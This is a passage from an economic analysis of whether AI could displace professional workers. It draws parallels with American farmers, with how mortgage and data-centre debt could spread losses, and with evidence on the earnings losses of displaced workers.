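Pay reacts slowly, and ADP's base salary figures leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of income in some of the most exposed professions. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay has already grown slightly more slowly in exposed jobs.

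Employment among experienced workers in exposed occupations would be a better indicator of displacement, especially alongside the rate at which they lose their jobs. A hiring freeze alone does these workers little harm, so if their employment fell for a sustained period and dismissals rose without a recession, the changes would be hard to attribute to anything but displacement. Through June 2026, the ADP data showed neither change.

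## When does cheaper work mean fewer workers?

Cheaper work means fewer workers when customers buy only a little more as the price falls. Food is the classic case, which is why bigger harvests left farmers as a group with less money. Demand for some professional services, such as software, probably has more room to grow, so employers could want more people even if AI makes those services cheaper. But even strong demand protects jobs only while part of the work needs a person.

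### Why bigger harvests earned less

Economists measure customers' response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Ezekiel and Bean (1933), in *Economic Bases for the Agricultural Adjustment Act*, wrote that demand for food as a whole was "quite inelastic" because "the human stomach sets the limit", and that the area of people's skin limited demand for clothing in much the same way. Both men were government advisers defending the Act, but later estimates support them. Heady, in *The farm problem defined*, puts the elasticity at about 0.6 for cattle, 0.4 for hogs and 0.2 for eggs and milk, and at below 0.4 for wheat eaten as food.

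Heady gives an example with an elasticity of 0.5. Farmers sell 100 million units at $1 each and earn $100 million. The next year they grow 10 percent more, and the price has to fall by 20 percent for them to sell it all, so they earn $88 million.

No farmer could escape this by refusing to modernise. One farm's output was too small to affect the price, so a farmer who gave up his tractor would have sold less wheat at the same low price. When a farmer quit, a neighbour usually took over the land, which had few other uses. Total output therefore stayed high, and incomes could recover only if fewer people shared the revenue. Between 1940 and 1959, American farms raised production by 52 percent while using 47 percent less labour.

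Shoppers also didn't get the full benefit of lower farm prices. According to Ezekiel and Bean, farmers' prices for 14 major foods fell by 62 percent from 1929 to February 1933, but shop prices fell by only 43 percent because the costs of transport and selling barely changed.

Rising productivity is a weak explanation for both the farm crisis of the 1920s and the crash after 1929. *The Shaky Foundation of Farm Policy in the United States* (Zobbe and Paarlberg 2003) shows that farm productivity was no higher in 1929 than in 1920, and attributes the crisis to monetary and financial turmoil instead. Inelastic demand would still have made the sudden price falls worse. With an elasticity of 0.3, if customers want 10 percent less food at every price and farmers harvest the same crop, the price falls by about 30 percent.

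### A rule for employment

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives a simple rule for how productivity affects the number of workers in an industry. Suppose L workers each produce A units, so output is A × L. If competition keeps the price equal to the cost of labour, the price is w/A, where w is the wage. If demand also has a constant elasticity e, dividing the price by A multiplies purchases by A^e. The number of workers needed is purchases divided by what each worker produces:

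L = constant × A^e ÷ A = constant × A^(e − 1)

The constant covers the wage and the size of the market. When productivity doubles, the price halves, and the result depends on e.

| Elasticity (e) | Purchases | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Up 23 percent | Down 38 percent |
| 1 | Up 100 percent | No change |
| 1.5 | Up 183 percent | Up 41 percent |

Commentators usually call the last case the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient use of coal could increase the amount burned. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, quoted in Fortune (2026), expects the same of "cheaper legal services, consulting services and financial services". According to another Fortune article (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argued in May that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people concentrate on the other 10 percent and become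 ten times as productive.

All of those people would keep their jobs only if customers bought ten times as much, which requires a demand elasticity of at least 1. At 0.3, under Bessen's rule, only one in five would still have work. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. Under Bessen's rule, speed alone does not destroy jobs, because faster progress creates them faster where demand is elastic, but it leaves people less time to move where demand is inelastic.

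Measured productivity gains are much smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts them at 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. By the rule, gains of that size would cut employment by 9 to 17 percent if the elasticity is 0.3 and raise it by 7 to 14 percent if it is 1.5. Those experiments used older models than the ones now on sale, so current gains may be larger.

The rule is too optimistic when wages are only part of the price. If labour makes up 40 percent of the price, doubling productivity lowers the price by 20 percent, not 50. With an elasticity of 1.5, purchases then rise by about 40 percent and the number of workers falls by 30 percent. If a firm leaves its prices unchanged and takes the saving as profit, it needs only half its staff, whatever the elasticity.

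### Cotton, steel and cars

Elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed far more people. Makers of woven cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 by 2011. Employment in steel and car making also grew and then declined.

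| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen explains this by the different uses people have for a product. Someone will pay a great deal for a first set of clothes but will buy cotton curtains only when cloth is cheap. While the price is high, many uses are not yet worth the price, so each cut leads to many new purchases. Eventually people have all the clothes and curtains they want. Further price cuts then add few sales, and each gain in productivity reduces the number of jobs.

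Bessen calls these estimates very rough. They depend on an assumption about how people's valuations are spread, and imports also took some of the jobs late in the period. Still, elasticity fell so much in all three industries that moderate errors would not erase the decline. A profession that gains jobs in the first few years of AI could therefore lose them later, which is partly why Bessen limits his optimism about AI to ten or twenty years.

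### Who does the remaining work?

A rule about output per worker does not show which tasks people still do. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks that machines or people can perform. Automation takes tasks away from people, which reduces demand for labour, but it also makes the product cheaper, which can increase demand for the tasks people keep. New tasks that people do better than machines may also increase demand for labour. When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied this model to industry data, they attributed the slower job growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

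Cash machines are the usual example of automation turning out well for workers. According to Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*, the average urban bank branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but cheaper branches led banks to open 43 percent more of them in cities. These figures imply that 18 to 19 urban tellers remained for every 20 at the start, so demand offset most of the job losses but not all of them.

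Self-checkout tills can displace workers with little benefit to anyone. They move the cashier's work to the customer and barely lower the price of groceries, so shops need fewer cashiers and sell no more food. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call this "so-so automation".

Workers can lose out even when demand for their product is booming. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* describes two machines that transformed the English cotton industry. Spinning machines, developed in the 1770s, put people who spun at home out of work, but cheap yarn created so much weaving work that many of them became weavers. The power loom came about a generation later and could produce more cloth than 10 to 20 handweavers. Handloom weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 by 1820. Their pay fell even though the industry was growing rapidly, because the extra demand went to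 factories that had little use for them.

The rule would fail if AI could do every task in a service. Under the rule, automating 90 percent of a job and then 99 percent creates more and more work for people as long as demand stays elastic. At 100 percent, no human work remains, however much customers buy. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds a similar limit in a formal model. Once AI's productivity passes a certain threshold, producers of final goods employ none of the workers it can replace, though some of those workers move into producing AI.

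Automation has rarely eliminated an entire occupation. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. This record offers limited reassurance about AI, because earlier machines could do only a narrow range of tasks. The economist Anton Korinek told Knowable Magazine that an AI able to do any cognitive task might leave people few economic roles of their own.

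Demand may also have to be much more elastic than the rule implies if AI fills whole positions. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. With an elasticity of 1.5, at which the rule predicts more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, and firms cut more human jobs by not hiring than by dismissing people. With elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rose by less than one point. AI ended up doing about a third of the work at every elasticity, but when demand was very elastic, firms could give it new positions instead of existing ones. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they illustrate the danger but do not estimate its size.

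### What customers have done so far

Elastic demand seems most plausible in the software profession. Many small businesses have tasks that a custom program could do but that never justified hiring a programmer. The Irish Times' *AI is turning everything into a software project* (2026) describes cheap code spreading into many such uses, not all of them worthwhile. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) also argues for new uses but leaves open whether demand will grow by more than costs fall.

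The job figures are mixed. SIEPR reports that advertisements for software developers have grown faster over the past year than those for other occupations, and that employment in coding-heavy work is still growing, though more slowly. This fits elastic demand, but it could also be a recovery from the slump after the 2021 hiring boom, and the youngest developers have fared worse. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) finds that job advertisements have grown more slowly at firms more exposed to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in all five broad occupation groups it examined. The estimated slowdown over six months ranged from 0.14 to 2.8 percent for each standard deviation of exposure.

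American lawyers have kept their customers so far. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that households' real spending on legal services is still above its pre-pandemic trend, even though more people now represent themselves. Companies have not clearly shifted work to their own lawyers. The share of privately employed lawyers working outside the legal industry was 28.7 percent in 2019 and 29.0 percent in 2024. Demand has not fallen faster since 2022 in the specialties where AI performs best.

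This may only mean that AI cannot yet do enough legal work to lower its price much. In an October 2026 test by the evaluation firm Vals AI, the leading model fully passed about a quarter of the tasks in a legal benchmark. Until clients can buy the same advice for considerably less, we can't learn much from their spending about how demand responds to price. An earlier wave of automation is mildly encouraging. Software for searching documents in lawsuits became a booming business, and Bessen notes that the number of paralegals rose along with it.

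*The Jevons Paradox and Insatiable Humans* (Maksymov, 2026) treats a fourfold increase in the number of American accountants as the cleanest modern test of the paradox. But a larger economy and more regulation would also have created work for accountants, so the increase cannot show how customers respond to price alone.

### Which professions are most like wheat?

Professional work is most like wheat when something other than price determines how much of it people need. A person files one tax return a year and a company needs one annual audit, however little they cost. Payroll and routine bookkeeping are similar. AI that doubled productivity in this work would probably reduce the number of people doing it, unless they could sell clients something new, such as financial advice.

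Custom software and legal help for people who now go without it look more like cotton cloth in 1810, in that people would use much more of them at a lower price. Routine translation may be closer to handloom weaving. People will probably translate far more when it costs almost nothing, but many new customers will be satisfied with the machine's version and never hire a translator. Medical imaging is harder to classify. Reading a scan is only part of its cost, so cheaper reading may not lower the price much, and doctors and insurers have more influence than patients on the number of scans.

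| Work | Likely response to a lower price | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, audits, payroll | Small | Wheat |
| Custom software | Large for now | Early cotton cloth |
| Legal help for households and small firms | Probably large | Early cotton cloth |
| Routine translation | Large, but much of it may need no translator | Handloom weaving |
| Reading medical scans | Probably small | Uncertain |

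These placements are judgements based on how people buy each service, and the ones for translation and medical imaging are the least certain. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* takes a similar approach, rating more than 900 American occupations by exposure to AI, need for a human and elasticity of demand. This combination is a better guide than exposure alone, though OpenAI sells the technology and has an interest in how people see its effects.

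Rising incomes increase demand for professional services as a whole more than demand for wheat. Heady estimated that when Americans' incomes rose by 1 percent, their spending on food from American farms rose by only 0.15 percent, while their spending on things like medicine and education rose much more. If AI makes people richer, many professions will gain customers in a way that farmers did not.

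The direction of the rule is well founded, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the elasticity of demand for most of these services. To do so, economists would need to know what clients paid for comparable work before and after AI made it cheaper, and how much more of it they bought. They can't infer this from the number of employed programmers or lawyers, because that number also changes with interest rates, the state of the economy and how much of the job AI can do.

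## Could debt force professionals out as it forced out farmers?

Displaced professionals could lose their homes to debt, but usually only after losing their jobs. A farmer with a mortgage could lose both at once, because foreclosure took the land he worked. In late 2026, few mortgages in well-off American neighbourhoods are in trouble. The borrowers who most resemble the wheat farmers of 1919 are companies that have borrowed to build data centres, since they too are supposed to repay their loans with income from what the loans paid for.

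### What each loan paid for

A farmer's mortgage financed the land that earned his income. When wheat prices fell, he had less money for interest, and the land securing the loan also lost value because buyers priced it by what its wheat could earn. A professional's mortgage finances a house, and a salary covers the payments. If AI makes an accountant's skills less valuable, the price of the house still depends on what buyers in other occupations, such as nurses and plumbers, will pay.

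This protection is weaker where one industry pays most of the high salaries. In a software city, many of the people who might buy a laid-off programmer's house also work in software. A slump in the industry could cut both the owner's income and the price of the house, much as low wheat prices cut both farmers' incomes and the value of their land.

A student loan is closer to a farm mortgage in one respect, because it paid for the skill that earns the borrower's income. But a skill can't serve as collateral. A farmer could often clear most of his debt by surrendering his land to the lender, whereas a lawyer can't hand back or sell a law degree. If AI makes the degree worth less, the lawyer still owes the full amount.

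### Who is behind on payments now

American households owed $19.1 trillion at the end of September 2026, including $13.4 trillion in mortgages and $1.66 trillion in student loans, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026). About 5 percent of the total was overdue. Derby (2026) notes in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* that this is similar to the pre-pandemic level and well below that of the financial crisis.

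Mortgage delinquencies have risen mostly in poorer areas. Liberty Street Economics' *Where Are Mortgage Delinquencies Rising the Most?* (2026), a study by New York Fed economists, sorts borrowers by the average income of their zip code. In the poorest quarter, the share of mortgage debt falling at least 90 days behind each year rose from about 0.5 percent in 2021 to nearly 3 percent by late 2025, while in the richest quarter it stayed low. Neighbourhood income is only a rough guide to who is a professional, but these figures give no sign that professionals are defaulting in unusual numbers.

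Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee a large share of American mortgages, also report few bad loans. The figures below come from *Fannie and Freddie* (McBride, 2026), a Mortgage Bankers Association survey quoted in *MBA* (McBride, 2026), and *New York Fed* (Farrington, 2026).

| Loans | Latest figure (percent) | Comparison (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae home loans at least three payments behind | 0.63 (October 2026) | 5.59 (February 2010) |
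| Freddie Mac home loans at least three payments behind | 0.62 (October 2026) | 4.20 (February 2010) |
| All home loans with a payment overdue | 4.42 (September 2026) | 3.99 (a year earlier) |
| Student loan debt at least 90 days late or in default | 10.9 (September 2026) | 9.4 (a year earlier) |

Student loans look much worse than mortgages, but AI is not the obvious reason. Delinquency has been returning to its pre-pandemic level, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that more than 2.6 million borrowers have moved into the Education Department's programme for defaulted loans. The rate at which student debt becomes seriously late has since dropped from 14.26 to 7.72 percent. These figures also combine graduates in professional jobs with people who never finished a degree.

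The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) finds that most families' incomes and wealth grew moderately, while a growing minority showed signs of financial stress. Late loan payments in the same survey rose from 12.2 to 19.6 percent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Federal Reserve Counted America's Wealth and Found a Fifth of Families* (2026). Wealth fell among families without a high school diploma, who are rarely professionals, and among families under 35, who include some professionals.

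Low default rates among well-paid people mostly show that they still have their incomes, so the rates are weak evidence of what would happen if many of these people lost their incomes.

### How long a household could hold out

A hypothetical analyst earns $130,000 a year and takes home about $8,000 a month. The mortgage, with property tax and insurance, costs $2,800 a month, and student loans cost $500. After a layoff, the analyst cuts all other spending to $2,700 a month, for a total of $6,000. The analyst gets no severance pay but receives $2,000 a month in unemployment benefits for six months, and the household has $20,000 in savings.

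The shortfall is $4,000 a month, so the savings last five months. The analyst misses a mortgage payment in month 6 and is three payments behind in month 8, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would count the loan as seriously delinquent.

| Household's income after the layoff | Monthly shortfall | First missed mortgage payment |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit only | $4,000 | Month 6 |
| Benefit, plus a partner who takes home $2,500 | $1,500 for six months, then $3,500 | Month 10 |
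| Benefit for three months, then a job at half the old salary ($4,400 take-home) | $4,000 for three months, then $1,600 | Month 9 |

Doubling the savings to $40,000 would delay the first missed payment only from month 6 to month 9, because the benefit ends between those months. Suspending the student loan payments would save $500 a month, but the money would still run out in month 6.

In the last row, the analyst first misses a payment five months after returning to work. If AI pushes more professionals into worse jobs than into unemployment, mortgage trouble could therefore appear while the unemployment rate is still low.

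### When selling the house stops being a way out

A layoff by itself does not have to end in foreclosure, because the owner can sell the house. Suppose the analyst's house is worth $440,000, the remaining loan is $350,000 and selling costs 6 percent of the price. A sale would leave the analyst about $64,000 after repaying the lender, enough to rent somewhere and keep looking for work.

If house prices had fallen by 20 percent, the house would sell for $352,000, and after costs the analyst would be about $19,000 short of repaying the loan. On the day of the layoff, the $20,000 in savings would just cover that. A month later only $16,000 would be left, so an analyst who had sensibly waited to see if another job turned up could not sell unless the lender agreed to take a loss.

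A fall in house prices does not usually cause default by itself either, since an owner who still has a salary can keep paying. The danger is greater when owners lose their income and their house would sell for less than they owe. Liberty Street Economics found that over the year to late 2025, the rate at which mortgage debt became seriously delinquent rose by nearly 0.6 percentage points in the counties where unemployment rose most, and by about 0.2 points where it was stable or falling. Falling house prices were also associated with more delinquency, though less strongly. These are correlations from a period of small changes, so they can't show what 10 percent unemployment would do.

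The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability found that most American homeowners have substantial equity, according to a Chinese-language summary, *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026). That cushion would shrink if many laid-off people in the same city tried to sell their homes at once.

Debt can also keep people from moving to where the jobs are. A homeowner who owes more than the sale would bring in has to cover the difference in cash before leaving. An old mortgage with a low rate also discourages moving, even for an owner with plenty of equity. On a 30-year loan of $350,000, principal and interest come to about $1,476 a month at 3 percent and $2,212 at 6.5 percent. Someone who moved to another city and replaced the first loan with the second would pay $736 more a month for the same amount of debt.

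Owning a home also kept many people in the Dust Bowl counties, but a family with land could grow some of its own food. An unemployed homeowner in the suburbs can be just as tied to a house, without that source of food.

### Debts that bankruptcy leaves in place

A bankrupt professional can usually get rid of credit-card debt, but student loans are much harder to get rid of. American courts cancel them in bankruptcy only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship", and the borrower has to bring a separate case to prove it. Many courts ask whether the borrower can keep up a minimal standard of living while repaying, whether the difficulty will probably last for much of the repayment period, and whether the borrower has made an honest effort to pay.

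Displacement by AI would fit this test awkwardly. A translator might be able to show that the old work will never return, which is stronger evidence of lasting hardship than an ordinary layoff. But the lender could answer that the translator is healthy, educated and able to do other work. A person who takes a job at half the old pay may well struggle to repay the debt but still earn too much to have it cancelled.

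Bankruptcy also does little for homeowners who owe more than their house is worth. It can pause a foreclosure and let them catch up on missed payments over several years, but that requires an income. Courts generally cannot reduce the mortgage on a person's main home to the home's current value. Congress tried to give bankrupt farmers that kind of reduction in 1934.

### Borrowing to build data centres

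Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. According to Federal Reserve figures reported by 樊, this borrowing now accounts for about 31 percent of new bonds from financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. Seven technology companies had more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). They have also made about $3 trillion of commitments not recorded there as debt, such as future leases and guarantees for other firms, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

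These borrowers are much like a farmer who bought land at the top of the wheat boom. Some smaller firms pledge their computer chips as security for the loans that bought them. If customers want less computing than the firms expected, both the firms' income and the value of the chips fall. The chip makers often guarantee part of that value and may own shares in the borrower, so they could lose sales and also lose money on their guarantees and shares. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. However, the largest builders earn a great deal from other businesses, which few wheat farmers did.

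Data-centre loans and professionals' mortgages face partly opposite risks. The mortgages go bad if AI does professional work well and cheaply, while the loans go bad if AI earns less than its builders hoped, in which case it has probably displaced fewer people.

Workers and the people who build AI could still both lose. Competition might make AI so cheap that it replaces workers without earning enough to repay its builders, much as good harvests ruined farmers by lowering prices. Or the boom in building AI might end in a recession, which could set off delayed job losses like those on mechanised farms after 1929.

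### Scenarios of a white-collar credit crisis

The best-known account of how AI could damage mortgages is CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028. The investment research firm wrote it with Alap Shah and calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and American shares have fallen 38 percent from their peak.

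The scenario begins when companies replace staff with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The people they dismiss spend less, other companies' sales fall, and those companies cut staff too. Software firms suffer early because many charge by the number of users, so a client that dismisses 15 percent of its staff cancels 15 percent of its licences.

Debt makes that loss much more serious. Suppose a software firm has $100 million in revenue, $70 million in running costs and $20 million in interest, which leaves it $10 million. If revenue falls by 15 percent and running costs stay the same, the firm has only $15 million to pay $20 million in interest. In the scenario, many such firms default in 2027. Their lenders are mostly private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, and some of that money comes from life insurers. Regulators then require the insurers to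 hold more capital against these loans, so the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market.

In the scenario, mortgages are the last debts to come under strain. The borrowers have excellent credit records and put down 20 percent, but their incomes no longer support the loans. By June 2028, San Francisco house prices have fallen 11 percent in a year, and delinquency is rising there and in Seattle, Manhattan and Austin, though it remains well below its 2008 level. The imaginary memo describes a mortgage crisis only as a risk for later that year, so the scenario is milder on this point than its reputation suggests.

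Investors took it seriously. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that week's market dip might be the first partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, responded within days.

Two steps in the argument are doubtful, and the first is the fall in spending. In one of the essay's examples, a company cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. Half of the $30 million saved on wages goes to AI, where it pays for chips, electricity and construction. The other half goes to customers through lower prices or to shareholders as profit. Spending falls only to the extent that the people who receive this money spend less of it than the dismissed workers did. That is plausible if most of it goes to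 the very rich, but the essay assumes an outcome near the worst case.

The size of the first shock also needs explaining. According to the essay, white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending, and a 2 percent fall in their employment would cut such spending by 3 to 4 percent. If the dismissed workers had spent as much as the average white-collar worker and then stopped all discretionary spending, the direct loss would be only 1.5 percent. The rest has to come from losses among the highest earners, or from people who still have jobs but are spending less out of fear. Both are possible but uncertain.

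The scenario's recession starts in 2027, so low unemployment in late 2026 does not refute it. Central banks are more worried that AI will fall short of expectations. The Federal Reserve lists this among the main risks to markets, and the ECB notes that share prices depend on very ambitious forecasts of AI firms' earnings.

### Could losses spread through the banks?

In the 1920s, small rural banks spread the damage from farm to farm because nearly all their borrowers depended on the same crops. Professionals' mortgages are less likely to start a similar chain of losses today. Guarantors such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac pool loans from the whole country, and federal deposit insurance, which began after the bank failures of the early 1930s, gives most depositors no reason to rush to withdraw their money.

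| Debt | Who bears the losses if borrowers can't pay |
|---|---|
| Farm mortgages in the 1920s | Farmers, then local banks, insurers and private lenders, and the banks' depositors |
| Home mortgages in 2026 | Homeowners, then mortgage guarantors, investors and banks, with taxpayers behind the government-backed loans |
| Student loans in 2026 | Borrowers and, for the large majority of loans, the federal government |
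| Data-centre debt in 2026 | Shareholders, then bond investors, private credit funds and large banks |
| Software company loans in 2026 | The firms' owners, then private credit funds and their investors, including life insurers |

The Federal Reserve found banks' capital near record levels in November 2026. But it also put the largest banks' exposure to the AI build-out at close to $1 trillion, EconoTimes reports. That total includes lending to technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and private credit vehicles, so a bank can lose money on data centres or software firms without having lent to them directly.

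Private credit funds are safer than a 1920s bank in one way, because many can refuse to return investors' money on demand. Some are already limiting withdrawals, and investors have been taking out more than they put in. The limits prevent a fund from collapsing suddenly, but the net withdrawals leave it with less to lend. A software firm whose loan falls due then has to find another lender at a bad time, as a wheat farmer did in 1921, and it may cut staff to get the new loan. Those professionals would lose their jobs because of their employer's debt rather than their own.

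## Where could displaced professionals go?

Professionals displaced by AI would mostly have to change occupations, whereas people who left the Plains could often move and stay in the same trade. Most people who lost long-held jobs in earlier mass layoffs found work again, but years later they still earned roughly 10 to 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. Many professionals exposed to AI have more savings and more widely useful skills than the average worker, but those advantages will help much less if AI can also do the jobs they would move to.

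### A new occupation instead of a new place

About four in ten of the farmers who left the 20 worst-hit Dust Bowl counties in the 1930s were farming somewhere else in 1940. Drought had ruined their land, but their skills were still useful elsewhere. An accountant can't make an equivalent move, because software that can prepare accounts in Tulsa can prepare them in Sacramento on the same day. Licensing rules or slow adoption by local firms might protect a profession in some places for a while, but moving to another American city would not usually restore the value of the old skill.

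Moving to a big city could still help someone find a different kind of work, since big cities offer more kinds. Exposed workers tend to live in such places already. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, find a correlation of 0.43 between an occupation's AI exposure and the density of the job markets where its workers live. They consider workers most vulnerable when they have highly exposed jobs and few means of adapting. The share of workers in this group is highest, at up to 6.9 percent, in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many clerks. It is only 2.9 percent in San Jose, but that figure leaves out well-paid programmers with savings, so it does not mean Silicon Valley has few exposed jobs.

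Americans also move much less than they used to. Axios' *Fewer people are moving* (2025) reports that 11 percent changed homes in 2024, the lowest share since records began in 1948, compared with 20 percent in the 1960s. (*Household mobility reaches record low in 2024* (2025) gives 11.8 percent, probably from a different Census Bureau survey.) Only one mover in five went to another state, according to National Mortgage Professional's *A Nation Of Movers No More* (2025), or about 2 percent of Americans in a year. Young adults move far more often. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Overall Mover Rate Remains at an All-time Low* (2017) found that 61 percent of people aged 25 to 29 moved between 2010 and 2015, down from 65.5 percent in the previous five years.

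### What losing a long-held job costs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) followed Pennsylvania workers' quarterly pay from 1974 to 1986. It focused on people who had spent at least six years at a firm and left while it was cutting more than 30 percent of its workforce, because few of them would have quit or been fired for poor work. It compared them with long-serving workers who kept their jobs. Six years after leaving, the displaced workers earned 25 percent less than expected. Their pay had begun to fall three years before the layoff, and three years after it, pay had nearly stopped recovering.

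The loss depended heavily on where they found work next.

| New job | Long-run loss, displaced from manufacturing (percent) | Long-run loss, displaced from other sectors (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Same industry | 20 | 18 |
| Different industry, same sector | 18 | 22 |
| Other sector | 38 | 34 (imprecise) |

People who had to leave their sector lost nearly twice as much as those who stayed in it. The switch itself may not explain the whole difference, because some of them may have switched only after nobody in their old line of work would hire them. Even workers who found a job in the same industry lost about a fifth. Part of the loss must therefore have come from leaving the old employer, where they may have had seniority or a good match with the job, though the study could not tell which mattered.

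Office workers may have a somewhat easier time. Five years after losing their jobs, people from finance and services were earning about $2,530 a year less in 1987 dollars, compared with $11,200 less for people from steel and other primary metals. But an insurance clerk in 1983 could look for work in other offices, whereas AI may reduce hiring in many kinds of office at once.

Losing a job in a recession is much worse than losing one at other times. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at a firm before a mass layoff.

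| Earnings loss compared with similar men who kept their jobs | Displaced in an expansion (percent) | Displaced in a recession (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 25 | 39 |
| 10 to 20 years later | About 10 | 15 to 20 |

They also added up each man's losses over 20 years, giving less weight to later years. The total came to 1.4 years of former pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. If professionals lost the same number of years' pay, the analyst earning $130,000 in the earlier mortgage example would lose about $182,000 at the lower unemployment rate and $364,000 at the higher one.

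The larger figure may be more relevant to AI, because Jaimovich and Siu found that routine jobs disappeared in recessions. Accountants whose work AI has taken over might likewise lose their jobs when few other firms are hiring.

These estimates may exaggerate the loss, because both studies compare displaced workers with people who kept their jobs for at least the next few years, and some of the displaced would have left or lost their jobs anyway. The results also apply only to long-held jobs. American employers lay off about 9 million people in a typical quarter, and Davis and von Wachter think that many, perhaps most, of these layoffs do little financial harm. The evidence on education is mixed. In Manning and Aguirre's review, one study found that displaced graduates' wages fell by 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for high-school dropouts, while a Swedish study found smaller losses among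 better-educated people.

### Places that recovered without their workers

Economists used to expect that workers who lost their jobs to imports would move to another industry or region. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Places versus People*, using American job records from 2000 to 2019, when imports from China were destroying factory jobs. They compared areas whose industries faced heavy Chinese competition with areas that faced little. To separate the effect of China's growth from changes in American demand, they used the rise in Chinese exports to eight other rich countries.

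In an area with exposure to import competition one standard deviation above average, the factory jobs lost by 2019 equalled 1.4 percent of the working-age population of 2000. Jobs outside manufacturing grew by 3.5 percent of that population, so the area had more jobs than it otherwise would have. But few of the former factory workers got the new jobs. Moves into other sectors accounted for only 14 percent of the fall in factory jobs, according to NBER's research summary *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025). Most of the new jobs went to young adults who were still in school in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job.

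The factory workers also became less likely to move away, whereas erosion in the 1930s made people on the Plains more likely to leave. Local ties may be part of the reason. Autor and colleagues note that many residents of factory regions were born in the same state, while only about one man in five in the worst-hit Dust Bowl counties had been. If displaced professionals behave like the factory workers, a city's total employment could recover while its laid-off accountants stay there for years on lower pay.

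### When one office job disappeared

The automation of telephone exchanges is a closer parallel to AI than factory closures are, because a machine took over one specific job. Operators, nearly all of them young women, connected calls by hand until AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed equipment that let callers dial for themselves. Between 1920 and 1940, dialing reached more than half of the network, and smaller cities usually switched all at once. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, find that the number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after the switch.

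Feigenbaum and Gross traced the women who held these jobs from one census to the next. They used family trees from a genealogy website, because many women changed their names when they married. They compared operators in cities that switched to dialling with those in cities that had not, and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, operators from the automated cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women who still had jobs, former operators were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. They were also somewhat more likely to have moved away. These effects would probably be larger in a modern workforce, because many women at the time stopped working after marriage regardless of what happened to their jobs.

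Women who reached working age after the change did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts had been, because offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

The pattern with AI has so far been nearly the opposite, with experienced workers keeping their jobs and young ones struggling to get hired. The telephone case gives some reason to hope they will find other work. But operators held only about 2 percent of young women's jobs, so most of the local economy could absorb the next cohort. Even then, job losses outweighed new openings where the Depression had weakened demand.

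### Who has the means to change jobs?

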